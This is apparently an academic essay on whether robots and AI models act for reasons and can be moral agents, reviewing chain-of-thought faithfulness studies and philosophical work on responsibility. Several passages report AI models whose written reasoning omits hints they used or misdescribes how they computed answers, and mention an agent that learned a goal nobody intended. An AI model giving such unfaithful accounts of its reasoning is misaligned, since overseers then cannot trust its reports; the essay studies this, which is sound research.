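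Google DeepMind released version 2.5 of the action model in November 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, describes a trial on Mercedes production lines in which humanoids picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate. The new version also has a mechanism that steers the robot away from physical hazards as it works, which raised the rate of safely completed tasks near people by 43%. If a mechanism like this changes the movement after the model has written its text, the text will only partly explain what the robot did.

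### When is a stated reason the real one?

Suppose the delivery robot writes that a patient has fallen and needs help, and stops. We can test whether this was its reason by seeing whether it drives on when the patient gets up or a doctor is already helping her. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) gives a similar example of a self-driving car that changes lanes because of a fallen tree. If the tree was the reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree isn't there.

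The test of changing the consideration also works for reasons that aren't outcomes, unlike Ward and colleagues' test for intention. For example, if Alice returns a book because she promised to, we can ask whether she would have returned it without the promise.

The robot could pass this test even if its text had no effect on its actions. The camera image might trigger the brakes and, separately, cause the sentence about the patient. To find out, engineers can replace that sentence with "The corridor is clear" and see whether the robot still stops.

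They can also add an influence that the robot's text should mention if it is a full account. For instance, they could add a note to the robot's instructions that its safety rating goes up every time it stops. If the robot then stops more often but writes only about patients, its account is incomplete.

If a fire door has also closed across the corridor, the robot will stop with or without the patient. This negative result doesn't show that the patient was irrelevant, because people can also have more than one sufficient reason for what they do. We would have to open the door and repeat the test.

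Foutter and colleagues state the condition about overwriting precisely. Let *o* be what the robot observes, *a* its movement, and *z*₁ to *z*ₖ the steps of its written reasoning. In their driving models there are three steps: a description of the scene, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre. The expression *do*(*z*ₖ = *z*′) means that researchers replace step *k* with another text, *z*′. A system is "mechanistically faithful" if, for every step *k* up to the last step *K*,

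$$P\big(a \mid o,\,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\,do(z_k=z')\big)=\sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} P(a\mid z_K)\;P(z_{k+1},\dots,z_K\mid z')$$

The left side is the probability of a movement after the replacement. The right side is its probability if the remaining steps follow from the new text and the last step alone determines the movement. The observation *o* doesn't appear on the right, so the camera images can affect the movement only through the text. If researchers replace "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right.

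This condition is too strict for acting for a reason. A porter who stops because someone has fallen still uses his eyes to avoid treading on her. Likewise, the robot's sentence could state its reason for stopping even if the camera directly controls where it stops, as long as the sentence, or the state it expresses, makes the right sort of difference to *whether* the robot stops.

We also have to distinguish a false account of a robot's reasons from a clumsy movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. A robot that writes that it will pick up a bottle and then knocks it over has such a gap, but it may still have acted on its plan. Similarly, a person who fails at something can still be right about why they tried it.

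### Tests on robots and cars

*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test in which a robot's model must choose a movement after only some of its reasoning steps. The experimenters measure how far this movement is from the one the model chooses after all of them. A large difference suggests that the missing steps mattered. On a set of robot tasks called LIBERO, leaving out the reasoning altogether made comparatively little difference, probably because the model originally moved without writing anything and could still do so.

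The text also tended to matter less in a version of the system that reasoned and moved at the same time, probably because the reasoning lagged behind what the robot was doing. Google DeepMind's newer reasoning model also reasons while the robot moves, but planning the next step early doesn't necessarily make the plan out of date.

Foutter and colleagues studied Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write a justification before choosing a path. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. The training often brought the path closer to an expert driver's even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

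They then changed the consideration by using an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to 66 real driving scenes. They tested Alpamayo and three planners of their own on these scenes, and another AI model, Gemini, judged the responses.

| Driving model | Reasoning responded to the hazard | Path responded to the hazard | Both, and in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
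| Trained for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Also rewarded for matching expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Also rewarded for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, the planner trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down, but sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but then steered without braking.

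The last column matters most, and its values are very low. If the first planner's reasoning and path had responded to hazards independently, we would expect both to respond in about 4% of scenes, which is close to the observed rate. The planner rewarded for consistency did somewhat better, but its 7.6% amounts to five of the 66 scenes, compared with three for the others. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, so the low scores may partly reflect how strange the pictures looked. The results give little reason to think that the written justifications controlled the cars in these scenes, though they don't rule out that they do so in ordinary traffic.

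Rewarding consistency made a clearer difference on about 20,000 ordinary German driving scenes. Gemini judged the reasoning consistent from start to finish in 43.4% of cases when the planner was trained only for an accurate path, and in 61.4% when it was also rewarded for consistency. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its movements without using that text.

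### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers have run many more of these experiments on language models without bodies. In an early one, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with solved examples, rearranged so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Turpin and colleagues also tried other influences, such as suggesting an answer. They reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found only one that mentioned the influence.

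Those models wrote step-by-step reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Newer "reasoning models" are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, so they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

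These figures depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One possible explanation is that a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the model's working, so the model has to address it, while a helpful hint agrees with an answer the model might have reached anyway. If so, a model's failure to mention a helpful hint is weaker evidence that its account is false.

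Models can give misleading accounts of their reasoning even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of these arguments probably isn't what produced the answer. Reasoning models did better than others but weren't entirely faithful.

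*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a 2026 result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint. They were as accurate as another language model that had read all of the reasoning. This suggests that what the model will do is often partly settled before it starts to write. But the writing may still affect what the model does. One can often predict what a person will decide before she deliberates, and she may still need to deliberate to reach that decision.

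### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with how it describes doing so. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

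The researchers found these pathways in a simplified replica of the model, so their picture is approximate, though they tested it by interfering with the original. Still, the method the model uses is clearly different from the one it describes. A likely explanation is that the model learned to explain addition from what people write about it, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever method gave the right answers in training.

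The model was wrong about *how* it added, and people make such mistakes too. Most people can't say how they recognise a face, but they can still be right about why they waved to a friend. The model also explained itself afterwards, in reply to a new question, whereas Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes its text before it moves. The addition example therefore shows that a fluent and sensible explanation can be false, but not that text written in advance has no effect.

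### People misreport their reasons too

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When the experimenters asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

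Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier that is similar to the ones with hints. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Many of them soon thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it towards the other, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they got the idea.

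In choice-blindness experiments, people defend choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about moral issues, and many people then argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

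If misreporting one's reasons showed that one had none, these experiments would count against people as well as machines. So Claude's 25% doesn't show that Claude has no reasons. But the comparison with people doesn't do much to show that a machine has reasons, either. The psychologists picked situations where people had little to go on, such as choosing between identical stockings. In ordinary life, many of our explanations pass the test of changing the consideration: someone who says she is going to the pharmacy because she has a headache usually wouldn't go if she felt fine.

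The experiments also mix up being ignorant of what caused a motivating reason with misreporting the reason itself. The position of the stockings was an explanatory reason for the shopper's choice, but she probably didn't think that being on the right counted in favour of a pair. Perhaps the position made the knit seem finer to her, and she chose the pair because it seemed finer. In that case she was right about her motivating reason and ignorant of its cause. The same might be true of a model that drifts towards (A), if models have motivating reasons at all. A professor's opinion is different, because someone could sensibly act on it. A model that relies on that opinion but writes only about chemistry should have mentioned it. And a person who explains his choice of a face by citing earrings that were on the face he rejected is plainly wrong about his reason.

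### What the tests can settle

These experiments can show whether a consideration affected what a system did, and whether it had that effect through the text. For Davidson, that is a large part of acting for a reason. One would still have to show that the system's states are a belief and a pro attitude, and that they cause the movement in the right way.

Even here, showing that the text has an effect isn't enough. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot to write "blue seven" whenever it sees someone on the floor, and to stop whenever it has written "blue seven". If they delete the phrase, the robot drives on. The phrase has the causal role that the overwriting test detects, but it doesn't state a reason. We would also want to know whether the robot responds to what its sentences *mean*. One test is whether a robot that has written that a patient needs help drives on when it learns that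 the "patient" is a training dummy. Another is whether it behaves the same way when someone rewrites the sentence in other words. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) paraphrased Claude models' reasoning for a purpose like this, and also cut it short and inserted mistakes.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that the existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. Probes and pathway tracing partly answer this objection.

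Neither kind of evidence shows that a system meets Scanlon's condition, which is that the agent *takes* a consideration to count in favour of what it does. A delivery robot could pass every test by stopping when someone needs help and driving on when nobody does, responding to the meaning of its sentences, and mentioning every influence that the engineers add. A functionalist might say that doing all this is what it means to take something as a reason. Someone who follows Scanlon could answer that the robot has learned from human writing which sentences go with stopping, but makes no judgement about whether stopping is worthwhile. Both expect the same results from the next experiment, so it won't settle their disagreement.

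A failed test can be more informative. If the engineers overwrite the sentence about the patient in many situations and the robot always stops anyway, the sentence wasn't what made it stop. The sentence might still be a true report of some other state that made the robot stop, just as a person can truly say she has a headache even though saying so isn't what sends her to the pharmacy. But if the robot still stops when the engineers remove the patient's need and every other reason to stop, then her need wasn't the robot's reason on Davidson's account or Scanlon's, whatever the robot wrote.

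## Whether a moral agent must act for reasons

The argument against robot moral agency assumes that only beings that can act for reasons are moral agents. A robot that passed every test of its reasons would meet this supposed condition. If the assumption is false, a robot might be a moral agent even if it never acts for a reason.

### The standard view

Philosophers who think a moral agent must act for reasons usually build this into the definition. Brey (2014) says that definitions tend to emphasise the capacity to reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. In "Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency" (2009), Kenneth Himma says that a moral agent must be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in ordinary cases. It must also be an agent, which for Himma means that mental states such as beliefs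 and intentions cause its actions. He thinks all of this requires consciousness.

Deborah Johnson starts from a similar picture of action in "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006), in which a mental state causes a bodily movement, which then helps or harms someone. The delivery robot moves and can affect patients, but Johnson thinks computer systems never intend to act. Courtenage (2023) notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that Johnson infers their lack of free choice from their lack of mental states. But Johnson doesn't regard them as neutral tools, because they carry the intentions of the people who design and use them.

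Reasons seem necessary for moral agency because they affect how we judge what someone did. If a porter shoves a patient aside, it matters whether he was angry, in a hurry, or saving her from a falling lamp. An empty trolley that rolls into her has no reasons, and nobody thinks it did wrong. The premise requires only that a moral agent be *able* to act for reasons. A nurse who forgets to check the robot's alarm meets this requirement, and she may be at fault even though she didn't forget for any reason.

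### Morality without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the premise in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), where they defend what they call "mind-less morality". They replace mental states with three criteria for agency:

1. Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the system can change its state without an outside event directly causing the change.
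3. Adaptability: experience can change the rules by which the system changes its state.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent that meets these criteria is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. In one of their examples, two agents in a hospital monitor a patient, use what they observe to make decisions, and adjust their procedures based on earlier treatments. One kills the patient and the other cures her. Floridi and Sanders think we can call both of these moral actions without knowing which agent is human.

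Whether something meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features we consider. A nurse who watches the delivery robot learn to avoid crowded corridors sees it adapt, while an engineer who knows the learning algorithm sees the robot apply one fixed rule to more and more data.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) objects to defining moral agents by the outcomes they cause. A patch of ice can make someone slip and hurt their back, but the ice does nothing wrong. This example doesn't refute Floridi and Sanders, because they require moral agents to adapt and ice doesn't. Her other example, a lion, is harder for them to answer. A lion interacts with its surroundings, moves without prompting and learns from failed hunts. It also makes a gazelle suffer, but we don't think it acted wrongly, because it has no notion of wrongness.

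Floridi and Sanders could accept that the lion is a source of evil and say that they never meant to blame it. They write, in a passage Semler quotes, that "there is clearly more to moral evaluation than just responsibility". Their example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Semler replies that Oedipus is a poor example because he plausibly has the capacity for responsibility. Oedipus also had reasons for what he did, despite his ignorance, so his case can't show that a being without reasons could do wrong.

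Still, their category is useful. A hospital needs to know which of its machines could cause harm in ways nobody specified in advance, and Floridi and Sanders suggest that we could modify, disconnect or delete such machines rather than blame them. But this sense of "moral agent" differs from the standard one, which is about who can do right or wrong. Causing something good or bad isn't enough for that.

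### Do we blame people for their reasons?

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) keeps the ordinary idea of responsibility but argues that it doesn't require acting for moral reasons. Its method comes from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which explains responsibility through the ways we hold each other responsible, such as resentment, gratitude and blame. Gogoshin thinks these practices track the capacity to reliably behave as moral norms require. A robot with this capacity would therefore be a responsible agent, though Gogoshin leaves others to determine whether engineers can build one.

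Part of the argument is that we can't observe people's reasons. We mostly ask about them after something has gone wrong, and people often answer with rationalisations. When a man helps a stranger, we rarely ask whether he is trying to impress the bystanders. We praise him, or at least don't blame him, and either response encourages him to help again, whatever his reason was.

Gogoshin also argues that blame directly influences only behaviour. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, which gives him an incentive to keep his promises. But the resentment isn't what makes breaking the promise wrong, because it would have been wrong even if his friend had never minded. According to Gogoshin, we "program" each other through blame from childhood, and many responsible adults may never reach the higher level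 of moral autonomy, at which people act directly for moral reasons.

Responsibility can depend on reasons even though they are difficult to observe. A nurse can't see an infection and relies on a thermometer, but she is worried about the infection, and she will reconsider if she learns that the patient has just drunk hot tea. Similarly, we think less of the helpful man if we discover that he was showing off. In Strawson's example, someone treads on your hand. It may hurt just as much if he did it by accident as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Gogoshin accepts that we care about such distinctions but thinks our practices can't apply them well enough, which may mean only that we often misjudge people.

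Acting without a moral reason is also different from acting without any reason. If the man keeps his next promise to avoid another quarrel, his reason is selfish but still a reason. So even if Gogoshin is right about how blame shapes people, every responsible agent we know of can act for reasons of some kind. To include robots, Gogoshin has to add that only compliance matters, however a system achieves it. Someone could accept everything said about the broken promise and still reject this added claim.

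Gogoshin also accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though we treat them as responsible. A lifelong swindler who understands what he is doing would then be less responsible than a robot that always follows the rules. Most people would say that the swindler *could* behave honestly but chooses not to. This ability is hard to explain without mentioning that he can recognise reasons to be honest and act on them.

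### Robots that respond to blame

Gogoshin distinguishes being blameworthy from being someone it makes sense to actively blame. A robot that met Gogoshin's standard could therefore be blameworthy, even though blaming it might seem pointless because it couldn't feel guilty and we couldn't forgive it. Institutions could compensate the victims and correct the robot, as they should when people who can't fully answer for their actions harm others.

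The Gradient's article on punishing robots goes further and argues that future robots could deserve blame. Robots that work among people will sometimes make mistakes that their designers didn't foresee. People correct each other's mistakes partly through criticism, so a useful robot should be able to learn from criticism too. The article proposes giving it "machine guilt", a state that represents that it did something wrong and how serious the wrong was, and makes it revise how it evaluates similar actions. This state needn't involve any feeling.

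According to the article, blame is a way to identify an action as wrong and to invite the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. On this account, a robot that can do wrong, admit it and report how it is changing would be a suitable target of blame on both counts, at least within the area it was trained for.

This is partly a reply to Sparrow, who thinks we can't punish a machine that can't suffer. According to the article, one reason to make human offenders suffer is that the pain of guilt helps them improve, and it would be better if a robot could improve without pain. The article adds that if we just enjoy hurting wrongdoers, we should question that desire. But some people think wrongdoers *deserve* to suffer, whether or not anyone enjoys it, and for them improvement without pain would not achieve the purpose of punishment.

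Suppose the delivery robot stays beside the fallen patient after a doctor arrives, and a nurse tells it that it should have taken the blood to theatre. If the robot just became less likely to stop, it would have responded to blame, but only as a spam filter responds when a user marks a message as junk. It might then drive past a patient who is alone. To learn the right lesson, it has to register that the doctor's arrival was the reason it should have left. The Gradient's article requires robots to be sensitive to moral considerations as well as to criticism, so its case for blaming them relies on their responding to reasons. It doesn't show that something could be a moral agent without doing so.

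### Doing wrong and being responsible

The premise may be true of one kind of moral agent and false of another. Semler distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, whom we can also hold accountable for what they do. Every responsible moral agent is a deontic one, but some deontic moral agents aren't responsible. If Suzie, a child, punches a classmate, she does something wrong, though she isn't fully accountable for it. We would say the same about a child we will never meet, so we aren't saying it merely to educate her. Another example is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, an adult with a cognitive impairment who kills without intending to and has some sense that he has done wrong.

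Semler also argues from excuses. If someone coerces Kanav into stealing a colleague's dog, he may not be responsible for the theft, but stealing it is still wrong. Since a person can do wrong on one occasion without being responsible for it, she thinks there could be agents who do wrong but are never responsible. One could object that Kanav's action counts as wrong only because he is *generally* responsible for what he does. She answers that doing wrong is the simpler capacity, and it would be strange if it depended on a more sophisticated one that he isn't exercising.

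On Semler's account, a deontic moral agent must be capable of intentional action and have moral concepts. A responsible moral agent must also be able to respond to moral reasons and understand why things are right or wrong. Both kinds need to be able to act for reasons, since intentional action is closely connected with doing so, and moral concepts enable an agent to act for *moral* reasons. A toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him follows a moral norm, but Semler doesn't count him as a moral agent of either kind.

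Her requirement that moral agents have moral concepts is easier to doubt than her requirement that they act intentionally. She says it would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards they can't understand. But unfairness seems to be a reason not to blame them, and she has separated blame from wrongness. Perhaps a toddler who bites his sister to get a toy does something wrong, even though he doesn't understand that it is wrong and it would be unfair to blame him. If so, doing wrong might require only an ordinary reason for acting, such as getting the toy. The lion example suggests that an ordinary reason isn't enough, since the lion also acts to get what it wants. Neither example suggests that something unable to act for reasons could do wrong.

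In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) draws on List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options using evidence, and have enough control to choose between them. These conditions don't mention acting for reasons, but an agent whose moral judgement controls its choice comes very close to acting for reasons. Dai points out that an AI system could represent complex moral judgements and still lack the control to act on them. For example, a hospital computer might correctly judge that blood should go to the operating theatre first, but have no way of sending it there.

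The distinction also affects when a responsibility gap arises. According to Semler, if a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe makes off with the money, the manager has done wrong but the giraffe hasn't. She thinks existing AI systems lack even the mental states needed for action. If so, the delivery robot did no wrong by stopping, and we should ask what the hospital did. A robot with moral concepts but little moral understanding would be more troubling, because it could do wrong without anyone being responsible for that wrong. Making robots more like moral agents could therefore create responsibility gaps that don't arise with simpler machines.

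### Must a moral agent question its reasons?

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, describes a machine that recognises the morally relevant features of a situation *as* morally relevant and applies the appropriate norm because of them. Such a machine does better than Kant's self-interested shopkeeper, but it isn't a moral agent in Kant's strict sense. Like Moor, she calls it an explicit moral agent, and she says it can be a moral agent "in a functional sense". She adds the ability to reflect critically on moral questions to Moor's list of what full moral agents have. She doesn't think functional moral agents are responsible for what they do.

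One reply is that moral reasons are often open to dispute, so a moral agent must be able to weigh them for itself. Suppose the fallen patient is embarrassed, says he is fine and asks the robot not to call anyone. His safety is a reason to call and his wishes are a reason not to, and sensible nurses could disagree about which matters more. If the robot gives safety a higher weight but can't consider whether this is right, then on this view it isn't acting for moral reasons, only for reasons that happen to fit somebody's morality.

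This is probably too strict a requirement for acting for a moral reason. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery, although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Semler discusses Nomy Arpaly's view that Huck responds to what makes helping Jim right, even though he can't explain it. If Arpaly is correct, Huck acts for a moral reason that his own reflection leads him to reject. Semler agrees that Huck responds to moral reasons but doesn't think he deserves moral praise, because he lacks the necessary understanding.

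Her verdict suggests that the ability to weigh disputed reasons matters more for responsibility. When we hold people responsible, we expect them to defend what they did or admit they judged badly. The robot can do neither if it can't question its weights. Misselhorn could accept this, since her functional moral agents aren't responsible anyway.

A different difficulty is that her account makes a machine's moral agency depend on people interpreting it as a moral agent. She says a chatbot that offers help to people in mental crises would stop being a moral agent if humanity died out, even if it continued to run just as before, while the last surviving human would still be a full moral agent. But whether a porter stopped because someone needed help doesn't depend on whether anyone is around to interpret him. If a machine's moral agency does depend on being interpreted that way, we may be able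 to *treat* the machine as acting for moral reasons, but it isn't clear that it has moral reasons of its own.

### Reasons that came from a designer

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä raise an obstacle to robot responsibility that would remain even if robots acted for reasons. They suppose for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They still doubt that it would be responsible, because they think it matters how an agent came to have its values.

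They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now loves working long hours, and endorses her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, even though they are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect.

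Beth still acts for reasons. She stays late because she thinks the work is worthwhile, just as Ann does. If Mele is right, acting for reasons isn't enough for responsibility. One can set out the argument about robots as follows:

1. An agent is responsible for its actions only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent isn't autonomous when it acts on values that it can't shed, unless it arranged this itself.
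3. Designers give a robot its basic values, and the robot can't shed them.
4. So a robot isn't responsible for actions that are rooted in those values.

One objection is that people don't choose their genes or parents either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the *kind* of influence matters. They imagine the son of a tyrannical soldier, who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years the killing starts to trouble him, so he gives up his old commitments and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine such a story about a robot.

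However, the son didn't choose to be someone who would be troubled by killing. Many people also can't stop loving their children or wanting to avoid pain, and the second premise seems to count these attitudes against them too. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution, unlike an engineer, has no intentions, because they accept that the source of a compelled attitude needn't be an agent. They could reply that people can shed *enough* of their values, but perhaps the robot could too, since they have already supposed that it can examine its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them.

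Beth's case may also seem worse than the robot's because the brainwashers replaced her own values without her consent, while a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Mele extends his view to beings that a devil creates with fixed values, but our intuitions about such beings are much less clear.

Many robots learn their dispositions instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Hakli and Mäkelä think this makes no difference. A system that learns by reward wouldn't do anything without a reward function, and its engineers choose that function. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as one of the robot's own pro-attitudes. But a trained system may pursue something other than what its engineers rewarded in training. For example, one of the CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin, although nobody gave it that goal.

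So the third premise isn't true of every learned goal, but this does little to make the robot autonomous. If the brainwashers had accidentally made Beth obsessed with golf, her love of golf would be no more her own than her love of long hours. Learning would help more if it let the robot notice where its values came from and revise them.

Courtenage also compares designing a machine to covertly manipulating a person. He distinguishes restricting what someone can do from controlling what they want. If you secretly arrange things so that a man can harm only one of two people, he may still be responsible for choosing to harm one of them. If you instead manipulate his mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything but harm, he isn't responsible. Courtenage thinks ordinary design is like manipulating the man's mind, because it determines the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses.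 But he allows that a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. Perhaps a robot designed only to be helpful around a hospital would qualify, while one designed to stop for anyone on the floor would not.

This exception makes design look more like upbringing, which can also be more or less controlling. The mercenary's father tried to fix his son's values in detail, while other parents teach their children to be kind but let them work out what that involves. In both cases, responsibility seems to depend on whether the resulting agent can examine its values and change them. The delivery robot can't, so it isn't responsible on this view. But this is a limitation of its abilities rather than its origin, so a future robot might overcome it.

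The manipulation argument also leaves open whether robots can do wrong. If Beth's new ambition led her to plagiarise a student's essay, the plagiarism would still be wrong, just as it was wrong for Kanav to steal the dog under coercion.

### Judging behaviour that is nobody's action

If moral agents must be able to act for reasons and robots can't, then the delivery robot's stop was no more an action than a lift's stopping between floors. We can still ask whether it was good that the robot stopped, but it is less clear which moral standards apply.

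In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that deontological standards don't apply to what robots do. These standards are based on duties and prohibitions, such as the prohibition on killing one person to save five. They conclude that robots should bring about the best results, as consequentialists would, even if consequentialism is the wrong moral theory for people.

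To see why someone might think this, suppose a surgeon kills a patient and uses his organs to save five others. Many people think the surgeon does something terrible, even though more people survive. If a falling branch kills one person and happens to save five, it breaks no prohibition, and we might be relieved that it fell as it did. If robots aren't agents, they can't break prohibitions either. A porter who has promised a unit of blood to one ward may be obliged to take it there, even if it would do slightly more good on another. A robot that isn't an agent can't make a promise, so it seems it should take the blood wherever it would do the most good.

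But the people who decide to build robots are agents. Talbot and colleagues accept that it is sometimes wrong to create robots that behave like consequentialists. They also argue that certain kinds of uncertainty can make it permissible, and sometimes obligatory, to create robots that follow moral views their builders think are false. For example, engineers who doubt that killing one person to save five is always wrong might still program a robot never to do it, because they could be mistaken.

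These qualifications matter in practice. If the hospital promises the blood to one ward and programs the robot to take it elsewhere, the hospital breaks its promise, and using a robot is no excuse. Talbot and colleagues' view makes more difference when the robot does something that nobody planned or foresaw. Even then, saying that the robot "should" have gone to the other ward can only mean that going there would have been better, because nobody can require anything of something that isn't an agent.

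Semler draws a different lesson from the claim that AI systems don't act. She argues that it is wrong to hand moral decisions over to them, even if they reliably get the right answer, because this replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. Both views could be true, since one is about how a robot should behave and the other is about whether to let it decide. But Semler's view seems too strong for minor decisions. A traffic light replaces a police officer's judgement about who should wait, and nobody feels wronged. Her view is more convincing for deciding who gets the last unit of blood, because the patient who goes without could reasonably want a person to have considered her case.

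## Robots and their supervisors as collaborators

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, starts from these two crashes. Google and Tesla assigned responsibility differently, but both assigned it to people and not the car. Nyholm thinks this is right, because such cars act in collaboration with people who set their goals and supervise them, not on their own.

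He is replying to Sparrow and others who worry about responsibility gaps, and he points out that unpredictability isn't enough to produce one. If you choose to use a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising program, you can be responsible for the harm it does, even though you can't predict or control it. He infers that a robot threatens human responsibility only if it is an autonomous agent in some significant sense. The rest of his argument goes roughly like this:

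1. A robot's behaviour leaves a responsibility gap only if the robot acts as an independent agent.
2. A robot isn't an independent agent if it pursues goals that people set, under people who can stop it, take over from it or change it.
3. Automated cars and military robots normally pursue such goals under such people.
4. So their behaviour doesn't normally leave a responsibility gap.

### Four levels of agency

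To support the second and third premises, Nyholm distinguishes agents by what they can do, at least within some limited domain:

1. *Basic* agents pursue goals on the basis of representations of their surroundings.
2. *Principled* agents do this within rules that forbid some ways of reaching the goal.
3. *Supervised and deferential* agents do this under an authority who can stop them or take control.
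4. *Responsible* agents can also understand criticism of what they do, and can defend or change it in light of principles.

List and Pettit's cylinder robot would be a basic agent. A footballer who tries to score without breaking the rules shows principled agency, and the referee's power to step in makes it supervised as well. Besides obeying, responsible agents can defend themselves against criticism by appealing to principles that they think the critic should accept too. Nyholm thinks this puts people on a more equal footing, because they owe each other justifications and can't just give orders.

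An automated car gets as far as supervised agency. It uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination, and it follows the traffic rules. A person in the car can overrule it, and so can the engineers who monitor its performance and update its software. But Nyholm says it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it does, or take responsibility for it as an adult can. He compares the car to a small child, who can cross the room to get her toys and follow her parents' rules, but can't yet argue about whether the rules are good.

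This was clearly true of the cars of 2017. A car with a language model could now discuss a lane change at length. It might still not be a responsible agent, because its words might have little to do with its driving, as in Foutter and colleagues' experiments. But suppose it changed its driving in response to good objections and ignored bad ones. Nyholm defines his levels by what agents can do, so he would have to say what else understanding criticism involves, or accept that the car had reached the highest level. It would then be harder to say that only the people were responsible.

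### Who started it?

Supervision can be a form of collaboration when the supervisor also sets the goal, but supervision alone is not enough. In Nyholm's example, a child who plays with her toys because she wants to is acting individually, even though her parents are keeping an eye on her. But if a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm thinks they are raking the leaves together, even if the child does most of the work.

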